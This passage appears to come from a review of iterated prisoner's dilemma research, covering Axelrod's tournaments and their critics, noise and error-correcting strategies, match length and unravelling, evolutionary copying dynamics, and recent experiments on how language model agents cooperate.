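Glynatsi and colleagues add a fifth trait, adapting to the pool. In most types of tournament, the typical winner's cooperation rate was close to the field's average. They suggest that this may explain tit for tat's early success, because a strategy that copies its opponents automatically ends up near the average. The finding is hard to use as advice, because a program that cooperated at the average rate but ignored its opponents' moves would match the winners on this measure and could still lose badly.

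Random sampling doesn't remove the influence of the pool, either. It gives every strategy in the library the same chance of selection, so the results depend on what people have contributed. Two of the 195 strategies, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, are identical, which gave that strategy double weight. The advice for unusual conditions is also based on only part of the data. After excluding extreme settings, Glynatsi and colleagues had 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with an uncertain ending and 117 with both.

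### How well the criticisms hold up

Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit for tat's success also depended on the format of the tournament, the scoring rule and the payoffs. To test the format, they split the 15 programs from the first tournament into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways. The winner of each group went on to a final, with scores taken from Axelrod's payoff table. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42% of the time, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25%. In a separate tournament with only the eight nice programs, tit for tat tied for last.

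The two programs that overtook tit for tat appear to have done so by defecting at the end of the match. They scored 600 points against it, while it scored 595, which is the result if both sides cooperate for 198 rounds and the other program then defects twice. Each player has 594 points after round 198, the defector gains 5 and then 1, and tit for tat gains 0 and then 1. Two nice programs otherwise earn 600 points each, so those five points can decide a final among them. The format therefore mattered, largely because everyone knew that the match would last 200 rounds. The second tournament hid the length from the players, which removed this advantage.

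The objection to ranking by points is that most sports count wins, and tit for tat can never win a match. The rankings by points and by wins were almost uncorrelated in the first tournament (−0.10) and clearly negatively correlated in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs (−0.45). Counting wins would therefore have changed the winner, but it is a poor measure of success in this game. Always defect never loses a match, even when both players score a third of what they could have. In Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, according to Axelrod-Python, a strategy built for extortion came second by wins and 18th of 19 by average score.

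Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that tit for tat might lose if a lone defection gave the defector a much higher payoff and the other player a much lower one. They don't test this in a tournament of their own, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners, and an older experiment in which people's cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% across seven versions of the game.

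In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore attacks the claim that tit for tat is robust. The claim came largely from a follow-up simulation in which higher-scoring programs became more common and tit for tat ended up the most common of all. When Linster repeated the simulation, tit for tat finished with only a little more than a sixth of the population, though it had started with just one sixty-third. Linster's other results are more damaging to the claim. Across all the starting mixes of the 63 programs, tit for tat became the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time. When the field instead contained every strategy that needs at most two internal states, grim trigger, which never forgives, usually took more than half of the population.

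Binmore also disputes that success requires niceness. In long simulations by Probst that kept introducing new strategies, programs that began by trying to exploit their opponents eventually replaced programs like tit for tat. The simplest of them defects until its opponent also defects, then starts to cooperate. Two copies of it settle into cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so a population of them can be almost as cooperative as a population of tit for tat players. Axelrod replied that such programs need naive opponents to exploit and would die out along with them. Binmore accepts this for always defect but not for programs that can cooperate with their own copies.

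These objections apply more to the popular version of the claim than to Axelrod's own. Axelrod wrote that no strategy is best in every environment, and he published the programs that would have beaten tit for tat. He also recalculated the second tournament in six ways, each time giving more weight to a different type of opponent. Tit for tat won five of the six and came second in the other, which is good evidence that it could do well despite large changes in the mix of those 63 programs. Other writers made stronger claims, including one whom Binmore quotes as saying that only tit for tat can resist every rival strategy.

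## The effect of mistaken moves

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program made the move it chose and saw its opponent's move correctly. Other agents can fail at either. In a slip, a player makes the opposite of the move it intended, and both players see the move that was made. In a misperception, a player makes the move it intended but the other player sees the opposite, so the two have different records of the match. Researchers mostly study slips, which they model as noise, a fixed chance that an intended move is switched to the other one. The distinction matters because one of the best ways to recover from slips fails when players misread each other.

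### How one slip traps two tit for tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 3:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect (slip) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

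From round 4 on, each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can change the pattern. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until the next mistake.

To find the long-run result, let ε be the noise and p(t) the chance that a player cooperates in round t. A tit for tat player cooperates if the opponent has just cooperated and no slip occurs, or if the opponent has just defected and a slip does occur:

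p(t) = (1 − ε) · p(t − 1) + ε · (1 − p(t − 1))

Both players intend to cooperate in the first round, so p(t) = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. For any constant error rate, the second term shrinks towards zero and cooperation falls to one half, though a lower error rate slows the decline. All four outcomes of a round become equally common, which gives each player an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) calculate the same payoff in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

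Short matches in a benchmark can hide the effect of mistaken moves. At 1% noise, the chance that at least one player slips in a given round is about 2%, so the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and 82% of ten-round matches contain no slips. At this noise level, two tit for tat players cooperate in 95% of their moves if the match lasts ten rounds, 62% if it lasts 200 and 52% if it lasts 1,000.

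### Three repairs

Generous tit for tat ends the cycle by sometimes answering a defection with cooperation. More forgiveness ends it sooner but also makes defecting against the generous player more attractive. Suppose the generous player forgives a defection with probability q, and its opponent in a long match defects once and then returns to cooperation. The opponent gains 2 points by earning 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, in which case the opponent earns 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least as large as the gain if q is at most one third.

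An opponent who always defects earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q points a round, which is no more than steady cooperation earns as long as q is at most one half. The limit of one third is stricter, and the general formula in Axelrod-Python also gives one third for these payoffs. After a slip, two generous players who forgive one third of defections retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives, compared with nine times at the 10% forgiveness in Affonso's version.

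Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who is at fault. As Boerlijst and colleagues define it, a player who cooperates is in good standing, and one who defects is in bad standing unless it was in good standing beforehand and its opponent wasn't. Contrite tit for tat defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not. If two players use this strategy and A defects by mistake, A loses its good standing, so it cooperates in the next round while B retaliates. B keeps its good standing because A was in bad standing, and A regains its own by cooperating, so both then cooperate again.

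This repair works only if both players agree about what happened. If A misreads B's cooperation as a defection, A retaliates, but B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Because each holds the other responsible, they take turns defecting, just as two tit for tat players would.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers from both kinds of mistake. If A defects by mistake, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. A misread move takes one round longer to correct.

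The repairs differ in how much they give away to an opponent who always defects. These are long-run averages, and the last two columns leave out noise:

| Strategy | Cooperation with its own copy at 1% noise | Recovers from a misread move | Its points a round against always defect | Points a round for always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 50% | No | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives one third) | 97% | Yes | 0.67 | 2.33 |
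| Contrite tit for tat | 98% | No | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | Yes | 0.5 | 3 |

Contrite tit for tat is the hardest to exploit. Boerlijst and colleagues cite a proof by Robert Sugden that, when slips are rare, a player facing a contrite opponent does worse by departing from the contrite rule than by following it. Win-stay lose-shift is the easiest to exploit, since always defecting against it scores as much as steady cooperation. Defecting scores slightly more whenever the match might end early, because the defector gets 5 in the first round.

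Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, had learning agents (not language models) play 5,000-round matches against win-stay lose-shift. At every noise level above zero, mutual cooperation collapsed but the agents' scores stayed high, so a benchmark that reported only their scores would not have shown the collapse.

### Which repair wins in which pool

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three repairs using the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament with noise added, evolutionary simulation, and theoretical analysis. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat was even more effective when they had adapted. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust, and Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, adds that a more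 generous version did badly too.

A match between contrite and ordinary tit for tat suggests why the opponent pool matters. If the contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts the retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the ordinary player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the ordinary player copies the retaliation, and the contrite player treats that as a new offence. Contrition therefore repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes, unless its partner can also repair its own. Generosity can end the cycle whichever player started it. Once most players can correct their own mistakes, however, generosity has fewer to repair and still gives points away to defectors.

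Payoffs also affect which strategies succeed. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with always defect and in which successful strategies spread. When a lone defection earned 5.5 points, strategies like contrite tit for tat took over in 79 of 100 runs, and strategies like win-stay lose-shift took over in none. When it earned 3.5, the contrite strategies took over in 71 runs and those like win-stay lose-shift in 20. The simulations included slips but no misread moves, and this favoured contrition.

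A more general approach is to estimate what the opponent intended. Suppose a player expects its opponent to choose cooperation with probability p and then sees a defection. By Bayes' rule, the defection is more likely to be a slip than a deliberate choice only if p is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate. At 1% noise, the player must have been more than 99% sure that its opponent would choose cooperation, and at 10% noise, more than 90% sure.

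Mahadew and Shock built an agent that inferred its opponent's intentions while learning its rule, and compared it with one that took every move at face value. Against tit for tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better, although the two agents' results converged at 25% noise, the highest level tested. When paired with its own copy, it cooperated more than the face-value agent at 5% noise, but at 15% both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds and its score fell below the face-value agent's. Each copy's suspicion led it to defect, which made the other more suspicious. At 15% noise, therefore, inferring intentions helped against tit for tat but hurt when the agent played its own copy.

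### Axelrod's second tournament with noise

Knight and colleagues also ran their reconstruction of Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise, so a typical match contained about three mistaken moves. Mean cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The ranking changed substantially, and several programs moved from the middle to the top. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves. Tit for tat's cooperation rate dropped from 92% to 70% with the same code and the same opponents. It finished behind k42r, which can escape mutual retaliation but still placed only tenth.

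Knight and colleagues call this test "not entirely fair" to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have added error correction if the rules had included noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well people in 1980 could have designed programs for noisy games, but much better evidence that the original ranking depended on error-free play.

Some of the original entries handled mistakes well. In the larger field of 272 strategies, the best original entry came 16th without noise, fifth at 1% noise and third at 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that the more sophisticated entries were too complex for the stable, cooperative conditions of the original tournament, but that their extra mechanisms helped when moves went wrong.

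Rankings also depend on the amount of noise. Glynatsi and Knight drew the noise level in their random tournaments from the whole range between 0 and 100%, although above 50% a player makes the opposite of its intended move more often than not. When they kept only the 5,661 tournaments with noise below 50%, the top 15 strategies were all replaced. The new list included always defect and Grudger, the library's version of grim trigger. Noise in these tournaments averaged about 25%, which probably made forgiveness much less useful than it is at 1%. DBS, a strategy designed for noisy games, ranked highly only in the standard tournaments.

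### Mistakes by language model agents

For language model agents, a failed tool call can act like a slip, because the action that takes effect may differ from the one the model chose. A misread history or a garbled message from another agent can act like a misperception. Some experiments add slips directly. For example, Zúñiga Bolívar flipped 10% of the moves made by model-written strategies.

Invalid replies are another source of error. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 944 agents played four games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Failure to follow the rules was a major weakness, and in games with many such failures, an agent's rank could depend as much on how well it coped with its opponents' errors as on its strategy. If a benchmark replaces an unreadable reply with a default move, a formatting error will look like a decision to cooperate or defect.

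In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) separated the moves agents chose from the moves that took effect, using a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if enough players do it. In the main version, five players each chose stag, which earned 4 points if at least three players chose it and 0 otherwise, or hare, which always earned 2. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 or Llama 3.1 8B. A program reversed every choice made by certain players and showed the others the reversed action with a made-up justification.

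With one player's choices reversed, 97% of rounds succeeded. With four players' choices reversed, only 12% did, but 78% would have succeeded if the program had carried out the original choices in those rounds. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves, since reversing four of five stag choices leaves only one. The players did become somewhat less cooperative, but a benchmark that recorded only the executed actions would have greatly exaggerated the change. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting intended and executed actions separately.

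The results don't show how the models would respond to occasional random slips. The same players' choices were reversed in every round, matches lasted at most four rounds, and the five-player groups had no error-free version for comparison. The reversals changed both the moves players saw and the moves that took effect, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misleading information from that of failed execution.

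The format in which an agent receives its history can also matter. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a test that presents the same past moves as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The model plays ten rounds against tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect or a random player. The test averages the absolute change in cooperation across the four opponents, so a rise against one can't cancel a fall against another. A second condition pairs language models with each other to test whether interaction increases the effect of the format.

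Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) found in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* that as delays grew, language model agents began to exploit slow responses without being told to. Very long delays reduced these cycles of exploitation, so mutual cooperation first fell and then recovered. A test with only one length of delay could miss this pattern.

Language models can also apologise, which resembles contrition but may not change how they act. *From Apology to Action* (2026) proposes to test this by fixing the outcome of one round, such as mutual defection, and then recording separately whether an agent apologises and what it does next. A player using contrite tit for tat makes amends only through its actions, by cooperating while the other player retaliates.

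### Responses that error-free play never triggers

Noise can reveal hidden parts of an agent's rule. Two grim trigger players, for example, behave like two tit for tat players until one makes a mistaken move. At 1% noise over 200 rounds, the grim trigger pair cooperates in about a quarter of its moves and the tit for tat pair in 62%. Axelrod points out that a single misread move is also enough to make grim trigger defect for good.

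The same could happen with the language models that Pal and colleagues tested, which never defected when they played one another. GPT-4o's stated rule amounted to grim trigger, while Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after an opponent had exploited it. If each of the two models followed its rule against a copy of itself at 1% noise, long-run cooperation would be under 2% for GPT-4o and about 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.

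To see this difference without waiting for a random slip, testers can change one player's move to a defection in round 3 of a ten-round match and let both players continue normally. Two copies following GPT-4o's rule would then defect in every later round and cooperate in 25% of their moves overall. Two copies following Claude Sonnet 4's rule would take turns defecting and cooperate in 60% of their moves.

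## The effect of match length

The length of a match affects how many mistakes occur in it and can determine which strategy scores best. Researchers use the word "horizon" for three aspects of length: the number of rounds, what the players know about when the match will end, and the point at which the evaluator stops measuring. Players may know which round is the last, know only the chance that each round is the last, or know nothing about the end. The evaluator may stop measuring long before the agents stop dealing with each other.

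Confusing matches that have a known last round with matches that don't can lead to false conclusions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected such an error in their own benchmark of seven language models. They had compared the models' play with the prediction for a game whose last round everyone knows, which is defection throughout. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt contained no information about when it would end. The prediction therefore didn't apply, and the models' sustained cooperation, at 89% to 95% of valid moves, didn't contradict the theory.

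### Longer matches need fewer reciprocators

Take a pool that contains only tit for tat, with share t, and always defect, with share d. In a match of n rounds, two tit for tat players earn 3n points each and two defectors earn n each. When the two strategies meet, tit for tat earns n − 1 and always defect earns n + 4. Tit for tat has the higher average when

In longer matches, tit-for-tat can outscore constant defection even when fewer of the opponents reciprocate. Suppose an agent plays n-round prisoner's dilemma matches, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against t opponents that play tit-for-tat and d opponents that always defect. The agent scores more by playing tit-for-tat than by always defecting when 3n · t + (n − 1) · d > (n + 4) · t + n · d, which simplifies to t/d > 1/(2n − 4) for n above 2. The ratio of tit-for-tat players to defectors must therefore exceed 1/2 in three-round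 matches, but only 1/16 in ten-round matches.

A defector gains an advantage over tit for tat only in the first round, while two tit for tat players benefit from cooperating in every round. Longer matches therefore reduce the share of tit for tat players needed in the pool for tit for tat to outscore defection. Unconditional cooperators raise that share because a defector can exploit them in every round. If they make up a share c of the pool, the condition becomes (2n − 4)t > d + 2n · c.

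| Rounds | Share of tit for tat needed with no unconditional cooperators | Share needed if a fifth of the pool always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 48% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 28% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 20.4% |

In a pool of 10% tit for tat and 90% always defect, always defect leads 4.4 points to 3.9 after four rounds, but tit for tat leads 11.1 to 10.4 after ten. If the pool also includes unconditional cooperators, tit for tat has to outnumber them to lead, however long the match.

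### Unravelling from a known last round

Suppose both players know that round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. If both players will defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine brings no later reward, so both defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse of cooperation unravelling.

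The first step of the backward induction is much more secure than the rest. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about the opponent. Defecting in round nine is best only if the player expects the opponent to defect in round ten whatever happens before then, and each earlier round requires another assumption about how the opponent reasons.

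A small doubt about the opponent can stop the unravelling. A player might believe that the opponent plays tit for tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. The player could then play tit for tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against tit for tat, this earns 32 points, compared with 14 for constant defection. Against always defect, it earns 9 points, compared with 10 for constant defection. The late defection is therefore the better plan when 18q > 1 − q, or when q is more than one nineteenth, about 5%. An opponent who isn't committed to tit for tat then has a reason to imitate it for most of the match. Affonso cites a model of this kind by Kreps and colleagues, in which players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end.

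In experiments with people, cooperation unravels only partially. According to Affonso, cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10% and 20%, well above the predicted zero. *SODE* (2026) cites evidence that cooperation often collapses near the end, and that "resilient cooperators" can slow the collapse. When cooperation breaks down therefore depends partly on the opponent pool.

Cooperation unravels even less among many language models. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in every game, but only in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round would have earned them more.

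Affonso also announced the number of rounds and found large differences between newer models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may just not apply backward induction to these games. Opus averaged 71.5% over the whole game, partly because some of its opponents were programs that always defect and it rarely cooperated after a defection. Its last-round rate was therefore only about 15 points below its average.

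An overall cooperation rate can hide this behaviour almost completely. An agent that defects only in the last round has a rate of 90% over ten rounds and 99.5% over 200.

### When nobody knows which round is last

Backward induction has no starting point if every round may be followed by another. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows. Under the standard payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least one half, but tit for tat needs a higher value because it resumes cooperating once the opponent does.

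Suppose a player facing tit for tat defects once and then cooperates. The player earns 5 points in the first of these rounds and 0 in the second, after which both cooperate again. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 in each. Because the second round takes place only with probability δ, steady cooperation is at least as good if

3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

Alternating between defection and cooperation throughout the match repeats the same trade, so the threshold is still two thirds. Constant defection offers no gain once the continuation probability reaches one half, as against grim trigger. Since tit for tat reacts only to the last move, no more complicated plan can beat the best of these options. When the continuation probability is at least two thirds, neither of two tit for tat players can therefore gain by changing strategy. At exactly two thirds, the average match lasts 1/(1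 − δ) = 3 rounds.

Tit for tat would not necessarily win a tournament with that continuation probability. The earlier condition on the mix also holds for matches of random length if n is the average number of rounds. With an average of three rounds, tit for tat leads only if it makes up more than a third of a pool whose other members always defect.

A high continuation probability does not guarantee cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played GPT-5.2 with a continuation probability of 0.8. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, so tit for tat needs a probability of only 0.35 to sustain cooperation. With the same payoffs and continuation probability, people cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with the model and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game.

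### How Axelrod changed the length

For the second tournament, Axelrod replaced the known length of 200 rounds with a 0.346% chance of ending after each round, chosen to keep the median length at 200. He drew five match lengths in advance. Knight and colleagues quote four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308) and infer from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

An ending chance of 0.346% per round implies an average of about 289 rounds, so the match lengths drawn were shorter than expected. This probably had little effect on the comparison between reciprocity and constant defection. In a pool of only those two strategies, tit for tat needs less than 1% of the places to outscore constant defection at either length. The more important change was that programs no longer knew which round would be the last, so they could not plan to defect in it.

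When matches end at random, many may stop after only a few rounds. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, avoided this problem in tests of Qwen 3.5-27B by guaranteeing 200 rounds and then continuing with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang recommends comparing such games with controls of matching length that have a fixed end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) likewise separates sessions with a random end from sessions with a known one.

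### Whether language models respond to the chance of ending

The strongest reaction to the continuation probability comes from Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments in which language models played one another and classic strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The prompt told each model the payoffs, the past moves and the chance that the match would end after each round, and asked it to maximise its total score. No match could exceed 30 rounds. The two models that played under all three ending chances reacted very differently:

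| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | about 4 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | about 1.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The older Gemini 1.5 Flash also cooperated less when the chance of the match ending rose from 10% to 25%. Its cooperation rate fell from 63.1% to 47.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

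Gemini 2.5 Flash's switch to defection made sense, because when a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, always defecting against a tit for tat player earns an expected 5.3 points a match, while always cooperating earns 4. The opponents' moves can't explain most of the change, because about three quarters of all moves in these short matches came in the first round, before the opponent had done anything.

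GPT-4o mini's increase is harder to interpret because the shorter matches could have raised its cooperation rate without any change in the model's rule. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the increase as a shift to almost pure cooperation. In the 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation but did so only 15.5% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, and shorter matches leave fewer rounds for retaliation. Each tournament also ran only once, and in the 10% and 75% tournaments the pool changed from phase to phase as successful strategies became more common, so small differences between the rates mean little.

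The models explained nearly 32,000 of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros used two language models, a version of Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, to check a random tenth of these explanations for mentions of the game's length or its chance of ending. About 95% of Gemini's explanations mentioned one of these, compared with about 76% for OpenAI's models. The paper's breakdown by tournament implies lower rates, about 70% and 58%, but Gemini's is still higher.

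In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified reasons mentioned the horizon, and it almost always defected. In one exception, it cooperated after wrongly calculating that the match would last four rounds on average. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance of ending but still cooperated to "foster trust" in case the game continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the stated reasons help produce the moves. Gemini's error is suggestive evidence for this, but a firmer test would be to alter the reasoning and check whether the move changes.

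Other experiments found much weaker responses to match length. Pal and colleagues set the chance of a match ending at 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the same rules throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its opponent and after mutual defection. Tewolde and colleagues also found little effect, but they varied the ending chance only between 10% and 30%, a range in which sustained cooperation remained rational.

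Anwar and Georgalos describe the continuation probability, the chance that a game goes on for another round, as the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games. They cite earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to it. Similarly, in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, human cooperation fell from 56.1% to 28.5% when partners were shuffled, while the Qwen model cooperated in every round with or without shuffling.

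Keeping the same rule isn't necessarily a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B used grim trigger at every ending chance, and two grim trigger players have no reason to switch strategy even at 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was easier to exploit. It alternates between cooperation and defection against an opponent that always defects, so that opponent earns 2/(1 + δ) points more per match than it would from steady cooperation. The gain is about 1 point in a match expected to last 100 rounds, where steady cooperation earns 300, but 1.3 points in a match expected to last two rounds, where it earns 6.

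The range of continuation probabilities tested probably explains part of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior changed moderately between 0.9 and 0.75 and drastically at 0.25, far below any value that Pal and colleagues or Tewolde and colleagues tried. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also tested a wide range, using discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a game where agents could help one another and spread gossip. A discount factor reduces the value of later payoffs in the same way as a chance that the game ends. Most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more at higher discount factors. But the range can't explain all of the disagreement, since GPT-4o mini kept cooperating at a continuation probability of 0.25.

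### What a few rounds can show about weeks of use

A short test can't detect behaviour that begins after it ends. Danny Champion's program cooperates unconditionally for its first ten rounds. Against an opponent that always defects, it would cooperate in 100% of rounds in a ten-round test but 5% in a 200-round test, because it would defect from round eleven on. Repeating the ten-round test any number of times would not reveal the later defection.

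Repeating short matches helps detect rare defections, but it can still miss rates that matter in longer interactions. Suppose an agent never defects without provocation in 100 matches of ten rounds. If the chance of such a defection is the same in every round and independent of the others, this result rules out rates above about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. An agent that deals with the same partner once a minute for two weeks plays about 20,000 rounds. At a rate of 0.3%, it would defect without provocation about 60 times, and a single defection would be enough to end cooperation with a grim trigger partner.

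The chance of defection may also change as the history grows. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured cooperation while showing models between 0 and 80 past rounds. Without explicit reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length. Across the wider set of models and games, however, cooperation varied with history length, and the size of the effect depended on the model and the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros showed their models at most 20 past moves, and Tewolde and colleagues showed theirs three rounds, so neither experiment shows how the same models would respond to a record of several weeks.

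Short tests are more informative when an agent fails to cooperate than when it cooperates. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round of Affonso's ten-round games, which is good evidence that it would rarely cooperate early in a longer relationship under a similar prompt. Short tests also better suit agents that meet each partner only briefly, such as a shopping agent that buys once from each seller. For an agent that will work with the same partners for weeks, ten cooperative rounds mainly show that it cooperates early on.

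## Populations that change as successful agents are copied

The tournaments described so far kept the same opponent pool throughout. In practice, people drop agents that do badly and switch to ones that do well, a process researchers call selection. This changes the mix of opponents, and every agent's score changes with it. An agent that scores highest in the starting pool can still die out if its score depends on opponents that disappear.

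### Three models of copying

The replicator rule is the simplest model. It treats the population as a set of shares and leaves out chance. In each generation, a strategy's share changes in proportion to its score:

new share of i = x(i) · (score of i) / (average score of the population)

A strategy that scores 10% above the average therefore increases its share by 10%. The rule never introduces new strategies.

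The Moran process adds chance by following a fixed number of individual players. As *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes it, every player plays every other player and adds up its points. The process then picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its points, and the copy replaces a player picked uniformly at random. These steps repeat until only one type of player is left.

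Even if every type earned the same, one of them would eventually take over by luck. Each player would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population, so a type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. A type that starts with 8 of 12 players would take over in about 67% of runs without any advantage. A takeover rate therefore means little unless we compare it with the type's starting share.

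Chance can also let a rare strategy spread even if it scores worse than its rivals at first. Suppose one tit for tat player joins 11 players who always defect, with the usual payoffs and ten-round matches. The tit for tat player earns 99 points from its 11 matches, while each defector earns 114. But if it gets copied once, replacing a defector, the two tit for tat players earn 120 each and the defectors 118. Under the Moran process, the lone tit for tat player takes over about 16% of the time, nearly twice the 8% expected if scores had no effect on copying.

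In the third model, players compare payoffs in pairs. In the version that Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, player i looks at a random player j and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π(j) − π(i))))

Here π is a player's payoff, scaled from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. A player copies someone with an equal payoff half the time. At β = 1, the probability of copying is 52.5% if the other player earned 0.1 more, and only 73% if the other player earned 1 more, the largest possible gap. Players therefore often copy someone who did worse, and selection works through small biases that add up over many generations.

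### Always defect leads first, then dies out

The earlier example of tit for tat, always defect and always cooperate shows how the leader can change. If each strategy starts with a third of the population, the replicator rule gives these shares and scores:

| Generation | Tit for tat: share | Always defect: share | Always cooperate: share | Tit for tat: score | Always defect: score | Always cooperate: score |
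|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.00 | 24.67 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 29.6% | 22.34 | 23.18 | 19.06 |
| 3 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% | 21.81 | 21.80 | 18.31 |
| 4 | 36.6% | 40.7% | 22.8% | 21.46 | 20.57 | 17.80 |
| 5 | 38.7% | 41.3% | 20.0% | 21.33 | 19.55 | 17.62 |
| 6 | 41.6% | 40.6% | 17.7% | 21.47 | 18.76 | 17.81 |
| 10 | 60.5% | 25.9% | 13.6% | 24.56 | 17.87 | 22.23 |

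Always defect scores best in the first two generations, and tit for tat scores best from the third on. Always defect keeps growing until the fifth generation because it still scores above the population's average. By then, the always-cooperate agents it exploits have fallen to a fifth of the population, and always defect starts to shrink. It eventually disappears, leaving about 86% tit for tat and 14% always cooperate.

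A different starting mix can lead to the opposite result. In a population of only tit for tat and always defect, where tit for tat outscores always defect only if its share is above 5.9%, tit for tat takes over if it starts at 10% and dies out if it starts at 5%. The final state alone therefore can't show which strategy is better in general.

Axelrod used the same rule in his ecological simulation, which started with the 63 programs from the second tournament and allowed no new ones. Tit for tat became the most common. Harrington's program, the only one in the tournament's top 15 that wasn't nice, had placed eighth by exploiting weaker programs. In the simulation it grew for about 200 generations, then declined as those weaker programs died out, and it had disappeared by generation 1,000.

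### Why no strategy is safe for good

Axelrod's simulation allowed no new strategies to enter, so it couldn't test whether tit for tat would survive against ones that nobody had submitted. The usual standard for such survival is evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better than any rare newcomer in a population of its own copies. The newcomer must earn less against the established strategy than that strategy earns against itself. If those two payoffs are equal, the established strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own copy.

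Tit for tat fails this test because always cooperate ties with it in a population of only those two strategies, so selection can't remove the newcomer.
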